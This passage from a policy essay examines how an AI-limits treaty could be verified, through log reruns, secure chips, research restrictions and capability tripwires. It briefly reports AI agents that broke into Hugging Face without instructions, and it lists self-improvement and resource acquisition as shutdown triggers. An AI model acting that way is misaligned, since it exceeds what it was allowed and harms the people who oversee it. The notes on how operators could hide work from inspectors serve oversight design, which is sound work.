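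A more precise method is to rerun some of the work. The operator keeps a log of every job and regularly records a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. Inspectors later pick random segments of the log and repeat them, starting from the saved weights, to see whether they get the same fingerprint at the end. They could do this on a sealed machine that both sides have examined, which would report only whether the results matched and what kind of job it was. If an operator has faked 5% of the segments, the chance of catching at least one fake in k checks is:

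1 − 0.95^k

Sixty checks give a 95% chance of catching the operator. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the logged jobs account for all the time the chips were running, or the operator could leave the forbidden job out of the log. Rerunning an honestly reported job can give slightly different results, because chips don't always add up long lists of numbers in the same order, and an operator might use the allowance for such differences to conceal cheating. Researchers have not yet shown that the whole procedure works at the scale of a frontier data centre against a government determined to cheat.

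In the long run, the chips could do some of the checking. Aguirre describes chips that detect their location, connect only to approved partners, and stop after a licensed amount of work unless a regulator renews permission. Phones already contain similar security hardware, mostly to resist thieves, but these chips would have to resist their owners, who might have an intelligence agency's help. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips this secure would take two to five years to develop, and they had seen no significant progress in the year after it appeared. Until such chips exist, they want the hardware either monitored by inspectors on site or powered off.

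### Better algorithms and copied weights

Every compute limit weakens as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency grows sixfold each year. At that rate, in about four years developers could do with 10^24 operations what takes 10^27 today. Scher and colleagues assume a slower, threefold yearly gain and still conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. An agreement could lower its limits each year, but this would work only until the permitted clusters were too small to find.

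Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research itself. They think this is feasible because few people can do this research, with perhaps 5,000 technical staff at the top companies and only hundreds who are critical. Governments would interview these researchers and keep track of where they work. This would be a serious intrusion on people who have done nothing wrong, and Scher and colleagues admit that their system could help authoritarian governments. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

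A newer problem is that AI now does some of this research. The draft lets people keep running existing models, on the assumption that the models of August 2025 couldn't do much to advance AI. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this assumption is no longer safe. If so, inspectors would have to monitor not only what companies train but also what models are used for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder.

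No treaty can recall model weights that are already public. MIRI's draft would limit further training of older models to 10^23 operations, but a cluster of 16 H100s, small enough to escape monitoring, could perform that many operations in about ten weeks. The best response is to set limits before anyone trains and releases a dangerous model. For models that are already public, governments have to rely on better defences.

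### Countries that cheat or stay out

Under MIRI's draft, only members would have access to chips. This incentive could work well on most countries, because few can make advanced chips themselves. It would do less to keep China and the United States in compliance. If either cheated, the council could not act without its consent, and the other country's main remedy would be to resume its own work. Military force would be of little use between countries with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

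An agreement might still hold if both powers feared superintelligence more than they wanted it, and if each could see that the other was complying. Scher and colleagues accept that neither is worried enough yet, so they suggest starting with declarations, then exchanging information on data centres and giving notice of large training runs, and only later agreeing on limits. The institution suggested in the Call for Control could begin some of that work. The early steps would be useful even if the powers never agreed on limits.

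Leaving out countries other than the United States and China would matter less at first. Scher and colleagues guess that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would gain a couple of years before someone else did.

### Triggers based on dangerous abilities

A treaty triggered by AGI would run into the same disputes over definition as a national law. According to the UN panel's terms of reference, AGI has no universally accepted definition. By May 2026 Glenn had divided AGI into three stages, and he noted that some people thought the earliest had already arrived. Superintelligence is no easier to test for. MIRI's draft defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can safely test for that ability. In practice the draft avoids the need for such a test by treating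 any unauthorised work above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

Some proposals base their rules on specific abilities instead. UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), the Dutch edition of the panel's report, cites work on red lines by Russell and others and on "tripwire capabilities" by Holden Karnofsky. A tripwire is an ability that calls for stronger precautions as soon as a model has it, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Evaluators can test for that ability without agreeing on what intelligence is. A tripwire would also cover a model that was dangerous in one field but far from general. Governments may also find it easier to agree about weapons than about AGI.

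According to Glenn's briefing, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, would shut a system down when it could do four things without human involvement: improve itself by rewriting its own code, set its own goals, acquire resources, and act autonomously. Requiring all four seems too lenient. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without instructions, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they were rewriting themselves, so the rule would probably not have applied to them.

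Because ability tests come late and can miss things, an agreement would also need a compute threshold, as national rules do. Inspectors would watch the training runs that exceed the threshold, and the results of ability tests, repeated during training, would determine which ones have to stop.
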